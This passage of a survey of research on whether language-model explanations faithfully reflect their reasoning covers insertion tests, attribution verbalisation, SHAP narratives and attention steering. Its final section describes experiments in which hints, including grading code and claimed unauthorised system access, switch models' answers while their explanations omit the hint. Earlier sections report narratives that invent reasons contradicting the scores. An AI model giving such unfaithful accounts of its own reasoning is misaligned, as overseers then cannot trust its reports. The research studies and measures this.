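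In a larger follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure they used. One measure was a simplified version of the correlation that doesn't need the label probabilities. Parcalabescu and Frank saw no such trend with CC-SHAP, but they had far fewer models and only 100 examples per task. The two methods also measure different things. As *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* notes, a model can do well on a test of which words it mentions while its answer and explanation still draw on different parts of the input.

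*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the original insertion test to compare ways of generating explanations. A GPT model writes the insertions so that they read naturally, which makes the altered inputs more realistic. But a method could still appear to improve faithfulness just by making explanations longer.

### Testing the tests

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) checked whether such tests can recognise an explanation already known to be faithful. The study gave two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. For example, one copy learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should say no. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the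 second. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score, which choosing at random would do half the time.

No test beat chance on all four tasks with both models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP did better than the insertion test and simulatability. But on three of the tasks it was right only 47% to 56% of the time. On the fourth, a set of analogies, it was right 35% of the time for Qwen and 90% for Gemma. The analogy results are hard to trust because the false facts often didn't have the intended effect. The model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs.

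The insertion test scored 0% on every task. It gives only a pass or a fail, so the two explanations often tie, and Zaman and Srivastava count every tie as an error. The score therefore doesn't show that the test rated the unfaithful explanations higher. Other tests scored much higher when they measured changes in probability. For example, one test replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. Its score on the fact-checking task with Qwen rose from 0.8% to 82.4%. Zaman and Srivastava suggest using probabilities in the insertion test too, as Siegel and colleagues do, but didn't evaluate that version.

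### Asking a model which words mattered

A model can also explain itself by listing the most important input words. Such a list, called a prompted rationale, is easier to compare with attributions than full sentences are. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared prompted rationales with the top-scoring words from three attribution methods: attention weights, the gradient and gradient times input. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral on sentence pairs and on short biographies of medical workers. They also collected prompted rationales from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

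Human annotators had marked the words that justified the correct label. For "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing", they marked "five" and "ten". Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement with the annotators using the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect match. The table shows the best result of each kind when the methods selected as many words as the annotators had marked.

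| Model | Sentence pairs: prompted | Sentence pairs: attribution | Biographies: prompted | Biographies: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.9 | 48.7 | 52.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7 | 44.8 | 58.9 | 39.5 |
| Random words | 27 | 27 | 22 | 22 |

The advantage of prompted rationales is clear on the biographies but small or absent on the sentence pairs. It is also weak evidence of how the models decide, because in this part of the experiment the researchers told each model the correct label and asked it to justify that label. A model could therefore match the annotators without having used the same words to classify the text, or even without being able to classify it.

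To measure faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the selected words and counted how often the model's own prediction changed. By this measure, prompted rationales were generally less faithful than attributions. Before fine-tuning, however, the open models often gave the same label whatever the input, and their accuracy on the sentence pairs was close to the 33% expected by chance. If a model always answers "entailment", masking words won't change its prediction, so even a perfect rationale will look unfaithful. They suggest that this may partly explain the poor results for prompted rationales in earlier papers. Fine-tuning the models on the tasks made both kinds of rationale more faithful.

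The three attribution methods are also among the simplest, and two of them rely on the local gradient, which saturation and cancellation can distort. Methods such as AttnLRP might outperform prompted rationales by a wider margin, although the masking test is itself imperfect because masking produces unnatural text.

More recent models can still give inconsistent accounts of which words matter. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models rate the importance of each part of the records and propose changes that would reverse the decision. These changes should affect the parts they rated as important. Claude 4.6 showed relatively high agreement between its ratings and its proposed changes, but for most combinations of model and prompt, agreement was lower for single tokens than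 for whole fields. Changing the prompt didn't consistently improve it. Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence that the explanations are faithful, because both accounts come from the model and could share the same mistake.

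## Turning attribution scores into sentences

A developer can compute attributions and have a program or another language model put them into words, instead of asking the model to explain itself. Comparing the text with the scores tests only whether the text describes the scores accurately, since a sentence could match a heatmap from a randomised network just as well.

### Templates and GPT-3.5

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022; revised in 2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, compared two ways of writing such sentences. No reader wants every score, so they measure how much of the heatmap a text mentions:

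coverage = Σ |scores of the words mentioned| / Σ |all scores|.

In the forum example, the bold type scores 3 and the reason scores 0.2, so an explanation that mentions only the bold type would have a coverage of 3/3.2, or 94%.

They explained two BERT classifiers with integrated gradients. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. For the first kind of explanation, a program searched each text for high-scoring words and groups of nearby words, then inserted the best ones into a template such as "The words … are most important". For the second, they gave GPT-3.5 the predicted label and the text with a score after each word, and asked it to explain the prediction briefly from the scores.

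Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed the classifier's label from the text and one explanation, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. To avoid giving away the answer, the researchers removed the label and its close synonyms from GPT-3.5's explanations.

| Explanation | Reviews: correct guesses | Helpful | Easy to understand | News: correct guesses | Helpful | Easy to understand |
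|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

Participants rated GPT-3.5's explanations highest on both tasks, even on the news articles, where they guessed slightly less accurately with them. They found templates quicker to read but wanted more varied sentences and more context.

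A template can't misquote the heatmap because a program copies the words into it, but GPT-3.5 made several kinds of mistake. For one business article, it listed "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores. In a review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It also tended to leave out high-scoring words that seem unimportant to people, such as function words. A negative score means a word counted against the label, which is confusing when the label is "negative sentiment". GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in all the news explanations but only 72.5% of the review explanations.

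GPT-3.5's output also included assessments of the text that didn't come from the scores. It cast doubt on the label for 55% of mislabelled reviews and 23% of mislabelled news articles. This may be useful to a reader, but the scores only show what supported the label, not whether it was right.

The guessing results are hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 was given the classifier's label. A sentence about words "associated with positive emotions" reveals a positive label even after the researchers have deleted the label. This may be why GPT-3.5's text helped most on the reviews that the classifier got wrong. On those reviews, people guessed the classifier's label correctly 84.7% of the time with the text, compared with 74.5% with heatmaps.

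Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model, T5, to predict the classifier's label from the explanation alone. On reviews, T5 was right 94.3% of the time with templates and 81.3% with GPT-3.5. On news, it was right 91.9% and 69.2% of the time. The researchers took this to confirm that GPT-3.5's explanations were less faithful. However, GPT-3.5's results correspond to 65 of 80 reviews and 83 of 120 articles, and those totals match the sets used in the human study, which deliberately included many of the classifier's mistakes. The templates' results can't come from sets of those sizes, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap.

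### Scoring sentences before words

A classifier outputs a label, but a language model's answer to a question is itself text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, adapted attribution to this case with a method called MExGen. It splits the input into sentences, drops some of them and measures how the answer changes. The simplest version drops one unit at a time:

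score of unit *s* = S(whole input) − S(input without *s*),

where S is the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer. If the model's probabilities aren't available, S can instead measure how similar the new answer is to the original one.

Suppose a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. When only the biography's first sentence remains, the model replies that the text doesn't give her birthplace. The second sentence was therefore important, so MExGen then scores its phrases or words. It divides only the highest-scoring sentences, which saves many runs of the model. Another version, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by dropping combinations of neighbouring units.

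Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much the answer changed. For Llama 3 8B on reading-comprehension questions, L-SHAP scored 57.0 and an existing version of SHAP scored 38.5. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rank the parts of a news article by importance to its own summary. Its rankings scored 10.5 on one dataset and 13.5 on another, compared with up to 12.7 and 14.1 for MExGen. These tests favour MExGen somewhat, because they change the text the same way MExGen does to compute its scores.

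### Predicting a model's next answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used MExGen to test whether attributions put into words help predict what a model will do next. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 can't be answered from their passage. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered both questions in a pair, replying "NA" when they found no answer.

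GPT-5-mini then tried to predict each model's second answer from its first, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. An explanation's gain is the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the second answer with the explanation, minus the percentage without it.

One question was "Who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805?", and the answer was Arthur Woolf. The token template named "Arthur" as the most important token. The sentence template quoted the whole highest-scoring sentence, which also mentions a method that Woolf invented in 1804 to reduce heating and cooling. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to add nothing, rewrote the attributions more fluently. For comparison, the models also generated their own explanations, either by justifying an answer after giving it or by reasoning step by step beforehand.

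| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Template with the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attributions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

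To check whether the attributions mattered, Hong and Roth repeated the test on Llama 3 with randomly chosen sentences. These raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring sentence. A harder comparison would be to quote whichever sentence contains the model's first answer, which requires no attributions.

It is less clear why the sentences helped. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5-mini's input included the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If GPT-5-mini never received the passage, a quoted sentence would help partly by supplying some of it. This could also explain the poor results for the rewritten attributions. In the engine example, GPT-4o-mini kept the patent but left out the invention of 1804, which the second question might well have been about.

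The missing passage can't fully explain these results, because adding the top token to the sentence template cut the gain for Llama 3 from 16.9 to 8.9 points even though the explanation still included the sentence. GPT-5-mini must also have been sensitive to the wording. The results also depend on which model makes the predictions. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain for Llama 3 was still 17.9 points for step-by-step reasoning but only 3.9 for the sentence template.

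In another experiment, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each of the three larger ones, with or without their explanations as extra training text. When it answered the second question, the small model saw the passage but no explanation. Training on any of the attribution templates changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning improved the imitation of Llama 3 by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. This fits the idea that templates mostly supply parts of the passage, though it could also mean that a small model can't learn much from a list of important sentences.

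### Reasoning that also predicts other models

Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gains, but it might help by revealing what the passage says rather than how the model works. Hong and Roth therefore gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answer. The table shows the gains.

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama 3 | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen 2.5 |
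|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Llama 3's own reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 3.1 points more than the other two models' reasoning did on average. The same difference was 1.5 points for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen, so other models' reasoning provides roughly nine tenths of the gain. Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average. This larger gap overstates how specific the reasoning is to Llama 3, because predictions of Mistral improved least whichever model did the reasoning.

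One of Hong and Roth's examples shows how this can happen. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted 1890. With the model's reasoning about the first question, which included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted "NA". Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied the same information.

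A gain in simulatability therefore doesn't show that an explanation describes the model. Someone who can't see the router answer might correctly guess "helpful" after reading that it gives a concrete fix, even if the classifier looks only at bold text. A gain of zero doesn't show that an explanation is false, either. "Arthur" may really have been the most important token for the first answer, but knowing this helps little with a question about heating and cooling.

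The transfer results don't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful either. The three models may answer these questions in similar ways, in which case a true account of one would also help predict the others. An experimenter could separate the two possibilities by giving GPT-5-mini the full passage and using only questions on which the models disagree, because the passage alone would then not be enough to predict all three models' answers.

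### Stories about SHAP values

Explanations of tabular data are easier to check against their scores. When a classifier rejects a loan application, SHAP gives each feature a score, and a language model can turn the largest ones into a short narrative for the applicant. *How good is my story?* (2024) checks three things about each feature in the narrative: its value, its sign (whether it counted for or against the outcome) and its rank in importance. A language model extracts these from the text, and code compares them with the SHAP table. Using code for the comparison is sensible because language models that grade text are worse at verifying numbers than at judging general quality (*Quality Without Usefulness*, 2026).

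*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applied these measures to narratives about people who had received an unfavourable prediction. The sample was 100 people from each of four datasets, covering loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models wrote narratives from each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows the percentage of features that the models reported correctly.

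| Model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

The models mostly copied values correctly, but the small models made far more mistakes about signs. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models did this with over half of the favourable features, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods because they sound reasonable but contradict the scores.

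Having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour in every case in the promotion dataset. In 37 of 39 narratives, GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. Women in the dataset were more likely to have this amount of experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding a person's sex from the language model doesn't prevent such an error, because the error depends on their experience.

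In a third of the student cases, all three top features counted towards passing, yet the narrative had to explain why the student needed remedial classes. In these cases, both Mistral models invented problems, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%, so a student could be assigned to them even if the most important features were in their favour. This threshold may have contributed to the inventions, and a faithful narrative would have had to explain it.

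Some narratives also gave reasons that the classifier couldn't have used. GPT-4o mini told some students that poor health had affected their result, although the prompt stated that the classifier received no information about health.

These mistakes suggest that a language model may get a sign right because the sign matches common sense, not because the model used the score. *How good is my story?* tested this with altered SHAP tables, in which more past failures could count towards a student's success. The language models often changed the signs back, most often for past failures, where the altered sign was hardest to justify. The direction of these changes is weak evidence, because it largely followed from whether the student's value was above or below average. The difference in error rates between features is stronger evidence. A language model that relies on common sense in this way would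 be least reliable when a classifier had learned something strange, which is when an explanation is most needed.

Ratings may not reveal such errors. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, narratives scored 0.81 on a set of criteria meant to reflect human judgement, while the SHAP values alone scored 0.56. The features the narratives mentioned accounted for 94% of the total SHAP score. But this measure, like Feldhus and colleagues' coverage measure, doesn't check signs, so a narrative that reversed every sign could score just as well. The subtitle of *Quality Without Usefulness* describes narratives like these as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids".

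### Checking and revising a narrative

Since code can detect these errors, a language model can also correct them before anyone reads the narrative. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with the worst of four sets of narratives, to leave room for improvement. This set contained 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3, each covering four features. Across all features, 99.0% of values, 95.8% of signs and 90.0% of ranks were correct, but because each narrative covered several features, 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. The measure is also lenient about values, since a narrative that says "many absences" without giving a number counts as correct.

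In the simplest version of the system, one copy of a language model extracts the values, signs and ranks from the narrative. Code then lists the features that have errors, and another copy of the model revises the narrative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The count started at 30 rather than 31 because Claude's extraction differed slightly from the original one.

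More detailed feedback didn't help. When another component also gave Claude instructions for correcting each error, eight or nine narratives still had errors after two revisions. Adding a component to improve the flow of the text made the ranks less accurate on four of the five datasets.

The same extraction step is used to decide when a narrative is finished and to measure its accuracy, so any error it misses stays in the text and isn't counted. He and Martens found that it sometimes reported errors in correct narratives, and they reduced these false alarms by taking a majority vote among five language models. They didn't look for missed errors themselves, but cited an earlier validation that found none. Van den Bulck and colleagues, who used a different model for extraction, checked 100 narratives by hand and found the extraction fully correct for 94.

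## Building attributions into a model that writes explanations

Researchers have given attributions to the model that produces the answer and its explanation, instead of using a second model to put them into words. The simplest way is to add a list of important words to the prompt. Another is to add a layer to the network that links important tokens.

### Important words in the prompt

Language models often do better on a task when the prompt includes a few solved examples. In *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023) added a sentence to each example that named its five most important words as clues to the correct answer. They called the method AMPLIFY and tested it on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Gradients for models of that size take a lot of computation, and outsiders had no access to the models' weights, so AMPLIFY scores the words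 with a much smaller model, usually a version of GPT-2 trained on the task. Average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 56.8% to 67.2% for GPT-3 and from 60.8% to 72.7% for GPT-3.5.

These gains don't show that the listed words explain how GPT-3 works, because the scores come from a different model. AMPLIFY also picks examples that the large model got wrong and for which the small model strongly preferred a wrong answer. It then scores words by their contribution to the correct answer, so the list typically explains an answer that neither model gave.

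Much of the gain seems to come from the choice of examples. With randomly chosen examples, AMPLIFY's average accuracy was only 59.3% for GPT-3 and 62.0% for GPT-3.5. Krishna and colleagues also tried choosing the examples with the most faithful attributions, judged by how much the small model's output changed when they altered the top words. This gave 64.3% and 69.7%, about three points lower than their usual selection method.

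Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, computed the scores on the same model that receives the prompt, which is practical for models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared several ways of choosing important words for Mistral 7B, averaging over five datasets and ten runs. Accuracy was 57.7% with DeepLIFT, 57.5% with a version of SHAP, 57.6% when Mistral itself named the important words, and 54.6% with random words. The choice of words made some difference, but accuracy was nearly the same whether the words came from measured attributions or from the model's own claims about what mattered.

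Their tests of the original AMPLIFY are even stronger evidence that a method can raise accuracy without giving faithful explanations. They used BERT as the small model, and it answered only 20.9% of a set of five-option common-sense questions correctly, about the level of chance. Yet in one run, adding BERT's important words to the prompt raised the accuracy of another model, Zephyr 7B, from 56.3% to 68.0%. Since BERT couldn't answer the questions, the words that were important to its answers are unlikely to show how Zephyr answers them.

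Both methods also compute attributions only for the solved examples. For a new question, the large model writes its own list of important words and then answers. It may just be imitating the format of the examples, since nobody has measured which words influenced the new answer. Bhan and colleagues didn't assess the quality of these lists and advise readers to interpret them cautiously.

### From attention weights to a graph

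In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) aimed to make the explanations more faithful. Their method, G-Tex, uses versions of T5 and BART with 737 million and 406 million parameters, respectively. Each model has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

The researchers first train a base model to predict only the labels. They then select the attention head that matters most for the predicted label, from the decoder's last attention layer, and use its weights to find important parts of the input. There are three versions of this step:

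- The token version scores each token by the average attention it receives from the other tokens.
- The pair version scores two tokens from different parts of the input, such as the two sentences in a sentence pair, by the average attention between them.
- The span version groups neighbouring tokens with strong links into phrases and scores pairs of phrases.

Next, they build a graph in which every token is a node. The token version links the top 30% of tokens all to one another. The pair version links the two tokens in each of the top 30% of pairs. The span version uses all the phrases it finds, because there are only a few.

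They then add a graph layer three quarters of the way up the encoder. For each token *v*, the main version of this layer computes

new hᵥ = σ(W · [hᵥ, average of hᵤ over the tokens *u* linked to *v*]),

where hᵥ is the token's current vector, W is a matrix of learned weights, σ is a nonlinear function, and the brackets join the two vectors end to end. If one coordinate is 4 for a token and 1 and 3 for the two tokens linked to it, the layer receives a 4 and a 2 for that coordinate. Important tokens can therefore pass information directly to one another. The extra layer adds less than 0.3% to the number of parameters.

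Finally, the researchers fine-tune the whole model to write the label followed by an explanation, using human-written explanations as the target. The decoder writes both from the same encoder output, so the graph can influence the label as well as the explanation.

The graph records which tokens were important but not how important. If the bold markers and the word "because" were both in the top 30% for the router answer, they would get the same kind of link, even if one had a score of 3 and the other 0.2. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a token counted for or against the label.

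For comparison, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs that ended with "The most important tokens are" followed by a list of the same tokens. This gives the model similar information without changing its architecture.

### Two ways to count unfaithful explanations

Yuan and colleagues used Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test. They inserted 16 adjectives into each example, one at a time, and counted the example as unfaithful if any of them changed the label without appearing in the new explanation.

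They report the number of unfaithful examples in two ways. One divides it by the number of examples in which at least one insertion changed the label, and the other divides it by the number of all examples. Dividing the second percentage by the first therefore gives the share of examples whose label changed:

(unfaithful / all) ÷ (unfaithful / changed) = changed / all.

The table shows the token version's results on two tasks. The sentence pairs come from the e-SNLI dataset, and the pairs of common-sense statements, each with one false statement, come from ComVE. The changed-labels column comes from the division above and is approximate because the published percentages are averages over five runs.

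| Model and task | Method | Label changed | Unfaithful among changed | Unfaithful among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, sentence pairs | Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 17.7% |
| T5, sentence pairs | Tokens listed in the prompt | 33.7% | 43.6% | 14.7% |
| T5, sentence pairs | G-Tex | 32.7% | 33.8% | 11.1% |
| T5, common sense | Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 92.4% | 69.0% |
| T5, common sense | Tokens listed in the prompt | 73.9% | 93.3% | 68.9% |
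| T5, common sense | G-Tex | 63.5% | 90.5% | 57.5% |
| BART, sentence pairs | Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.0% | 57.7% | 22.5% |
| BART, sentence pairs | Tokens listed in the prompt | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| BART, sentence pairs | G-Tex | 33.0% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BART, common sense | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.4% | 91.1% | 70.5% |
| BART, common sense | Tokens listed in the prompt | 76.3% | 90.2% | 68.8% |
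| BART, common sense | G-Tex | 66.3% | 87.9% | 58.3% |

For T5 on the common-sense task, G-Tex reduced the share of unfaithful examples from 69.0% to 57.5%. But when an insertion did change the label, the explanations were almost as likely to omit it as before. The share of examples whose label changed fell from 74.7% to 63.5%, which alone would have reduced the share of unfaithful examples to 58.6%, about nine tenths of the improvement. With either method, only about six in every 100 examples had a changed label and passed the test.

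More stable labels are useful, but they don't make explanations more faithful. A model that gave every input the same label would have no unfaithful examples by this count, regardless of its explanations. The largest improvement that the paper highlights is a fall of 12.18 percentage points, from 70.5% to 58.3%, for BART on the common-sense task. Most of that fall also comes from fewer changed labels.

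The sentence pairs provide better evidence for G-Tex. Among T5's examples with changed labels, the share that were unfaithful fell from 47.7% to 33.8%, and this drop accounts for about two thirds of the improvement across all examples. G-Tex also did better than listing the tokens in the prompt, which helped T5 a little and BART hardly at all.

Even this result may partly reflect more stable labels, because a single failure makes an example count as unfaithful. If explanations omit the inserted word half the time, an example has a 50% chance of counting as unfaithful when one of the 16 insertions changes the label, and an 87.5% chance when three do. A model whose labels change less often can therefore do better on both measures without mentioning the inserted words more reliably. Counting insertions instead of examples, as Siegel and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

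### When the two measures disagree

In a separate comparison, Yuan and colleagues tried other types of graph layer. One of them reduced the share of unfaithful examples for T5 on the common-sense task from 73.7% to 57.0%, but among examples with changed labels the share rose from 87.2% to 92.1%. The share of all examples that had a changed label and passed the test fell from about 11% to 5%. Yuan and colleagues present this layer as an improvement, although its explanations were less likely to mention the word that had changed the label.

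The pair and span versions of G-Tex show the opposite pattern on this task. For T5, they slightly reduced the unfaithful share among examples whose labels changed, but raised the share among all examples from 69.0% to about 77%. Yuan and colleagues report that all their differences from ordinary fine-tuning are statistically significant and describe them as reductions in unfaithfulness, but the two changes among all examples were increases. On the sentence pairs, all three versions improved both measures.

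The researchers suggest that the task format explains this. Every common-sense input begins with the same question, so links between the question and the statements carry little information. In the sentence pairs, the label depends on how the two sentences relate.

On a third dataset of multiple-choice common-sense questions, T5 improved modestly with most versions of G-Tex. With BART, every method, including ordinary fine-tuning, had an unfaithfulness score of 100%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset and BART's sensitivity to insertions. The uniform score could also mean that something went wrong in the test, and in either case we can't tell from it whether G-Tex helped. BART's accuracy on this dataset fell from 56.9% to 52.7% with the token version and to 44.4% with the span version.

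### Whose reasons the model learns to write

The important tokens come from the base model, but the explanations come from the final model, which has an extra layer and further training. The final model may rely on other tokens to choose its label. The researchers could check this by computing attributions for the final model's labels and comparing them with the graph.

It is also uncertain how well the graph describes the base model, because attention weights are not necessarily good attributions. Yuan and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found highlights from attention more faithful than those from other methods. Sun, who also worked on G-Tex, later tested whether highlights showed where language models' answers came from, using passages that conflicted with facts the models had memorised or were irrelevant to the question. Neither attention weights nor integrated gradients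 helped much. The best method in most cases, MechLight, also uses attention, but it selects a head that carries information about whether the model is using the passage. The choice of head may therefore matter a lot.

Another problem is that the model is trained on explanations of why people consider the label correct, not why the model chose it. Suppose the graph for the router answer links the bold markers, while the human explanation is that the answer gives a concrete fix and a reason for it. Training would then reward the model for writing about the fix and penalise it for mentioning the bold type. The model would learn to use the graph only where it helps to predict the label or the human explanation. Yuan and colleagues also kept the version of the model whose explanations were most similar to the human ones, which again favours plausibility.

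This training may teach the model to mention the words that both it and people rely on. In the sentence pair about five and ten children playing, for example, the numbers matter to a person and probably to the model. But none of G-Tex's training examples show how to report a reason that people would not give.

The comparisons also don't show that the particular tokens in the graph matter. An extra layer that lets tokens exchange information could make labels more stable no matter which tokens it links. Bhan and colleagues used random words to test whether their attributions helped. Yuan and colleagues could have run the equivalent test by linking random tokens, but they compared G-Tex only with ordinary fine-tuning and with tokens in the prompt.

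Human ratings can't settle these doubts, because people can't see what the model used. Three doctoral students rated 100 explanations from each T5 model on a scale from 1 to 7. On the sentence pairs, they rated overall quality at 6.28 for ordinary fine-tuning, 6.06 for the token version and 6.37 for the pair version. The raters often disagreed, so these small differences mean little.

### Limits of the method

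Yuan and colleagues tested G-Tex only on models with a separate encoder. Most current language models have only a decoder, which predicts each new token from the vector at the preceding position. The researchers expect that the graph layer would need significant changes to work in these models. A developer can also use attributions to guide explanations as the model writes them, without further training.

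They also acknowledge that they didn't study what happens inside the graph layer, and suggest trying links of different strengths and other attribution methods. These could help, but the training target would stay the same.

In a 2026 thesis, Sun considers the approach promising but concludes that its benefits can depend on the model and the task. Sun also warns that poor highlights can limit the quality of the explanations they guide. In related work on fact-checking, incomplete highlights carried over into the explanations.

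## Steering attention with attributions while the model explains itself

G-Tex trains a model on human explanations, which teaches it to give the reasons that people would give. A developer can avoid this by changing the model's attention while it writes, without changing its weights. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) introduced one such method, Faithfulness Serum. It computes a heatmap for the model's answer, then prompts the model to explain that answer while giving extra attention to the high-scoring tokens. If a language model labelled the router answer as helpful because of the bold markers, the extra attention should make the model more likely to mention them.

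### Hints that change an answer

Alon and colleagues tested the method on answers for which they knew part of the real reason. They asked a model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and university subjects, then repeated each question with a hint that pointed to a different option. If the model switched to that option, they asked it to explain its choice, and they counted the explanation as faithful if it cited the hint.

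They used four kinds of hint:

- a statement that a "very reputable and reliable Stanford professor" had chosen an option and ruled out the others
- a block of metadata about the question, with a field for the answer
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer
- a piece of grading code that accepted only one answer.

For each hint type, the researchers collected 1,000 switched answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 from Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama, this took 1,182 questions with the professor's opinion and 3,378 with the grading code, so these hints changed about 85% and 30% of its answers, respectively.

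According to the paper, the hints named incorrect options, but in some of its examples they named the right one. In one, a model was asked on which day of a 28-day cycle ovulation is likely, and it switched to day 14 after seeing grading code that accepted only that answer. It explained that ovulation usually occurs around day 14. This is true and may have helped the model accept the hint, but the explanation is incomplete because the model had chosen another day without the code.

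Alon and colleagues counted citations in two ways. First, a language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged whether each explanation used the hint. Its instructions conflict slightly, because they count any explicit mention but exclude superficial ones. Three people rated 96 explanations by the same criteria and agreed with the judge 93.4% of the time on average. Half of those explanations came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers couldn't guide with their method, so the check is limited evidence of how well the judge rates guided explanations.

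The second way adapts Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test by looking for keywords. An explanation counts as citing the professor if it contains "professor" or "Stanford". The keywords for the other hints are less distinctive, such as "system" and "access" for the unauthorised message and "function" for the grading code, so an explanation about the nervous system or a mathematical function could be wrongly counted as citing a hint. An explanation that says "I ignored the professor's opinion" would also count as a citation.

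### Adding the heatmap to the attention weights

The heatmap comes from PE-LRP, the form of relevance propagation that also scores token positions, which Zimerman and Wolf helped to develop. While the model writes its explanation, the method changes the attention that each question token receives, with the hint counted as part of the question:

A′ = A + α · R,

where A is the ordinary attention weight, R is the token's relevance to the answer and α is the strength of the intervention. For Llama, α is 0.06. A token with an attention weight of 0.01 and a relevance of 1 therefore rises to 0.07, while a token with the same weight and a relevance of 0.1 rises only to 0.016.

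The method makes this change in layers 17 to 19 for every token of the explanation. Alon and colleagues chose these layers using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal vectors directly into scores for output tokens. Among several groups of three consecutive layers tested on 100 cases, layers 17 to 19 gave the best results for all four hint types. The procedure requires only one backward pass beyond the computation needed to generate the answer and the explanation.

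Attention weights normally sum to 1, but this method adds relevance after the softmax, and the published pseudocode doesn't rescale the result. If ten tokens have a relevance of 1, the weights sum to 1.6. These layers therefore take in more information from the question than usual, and in a different mixture.

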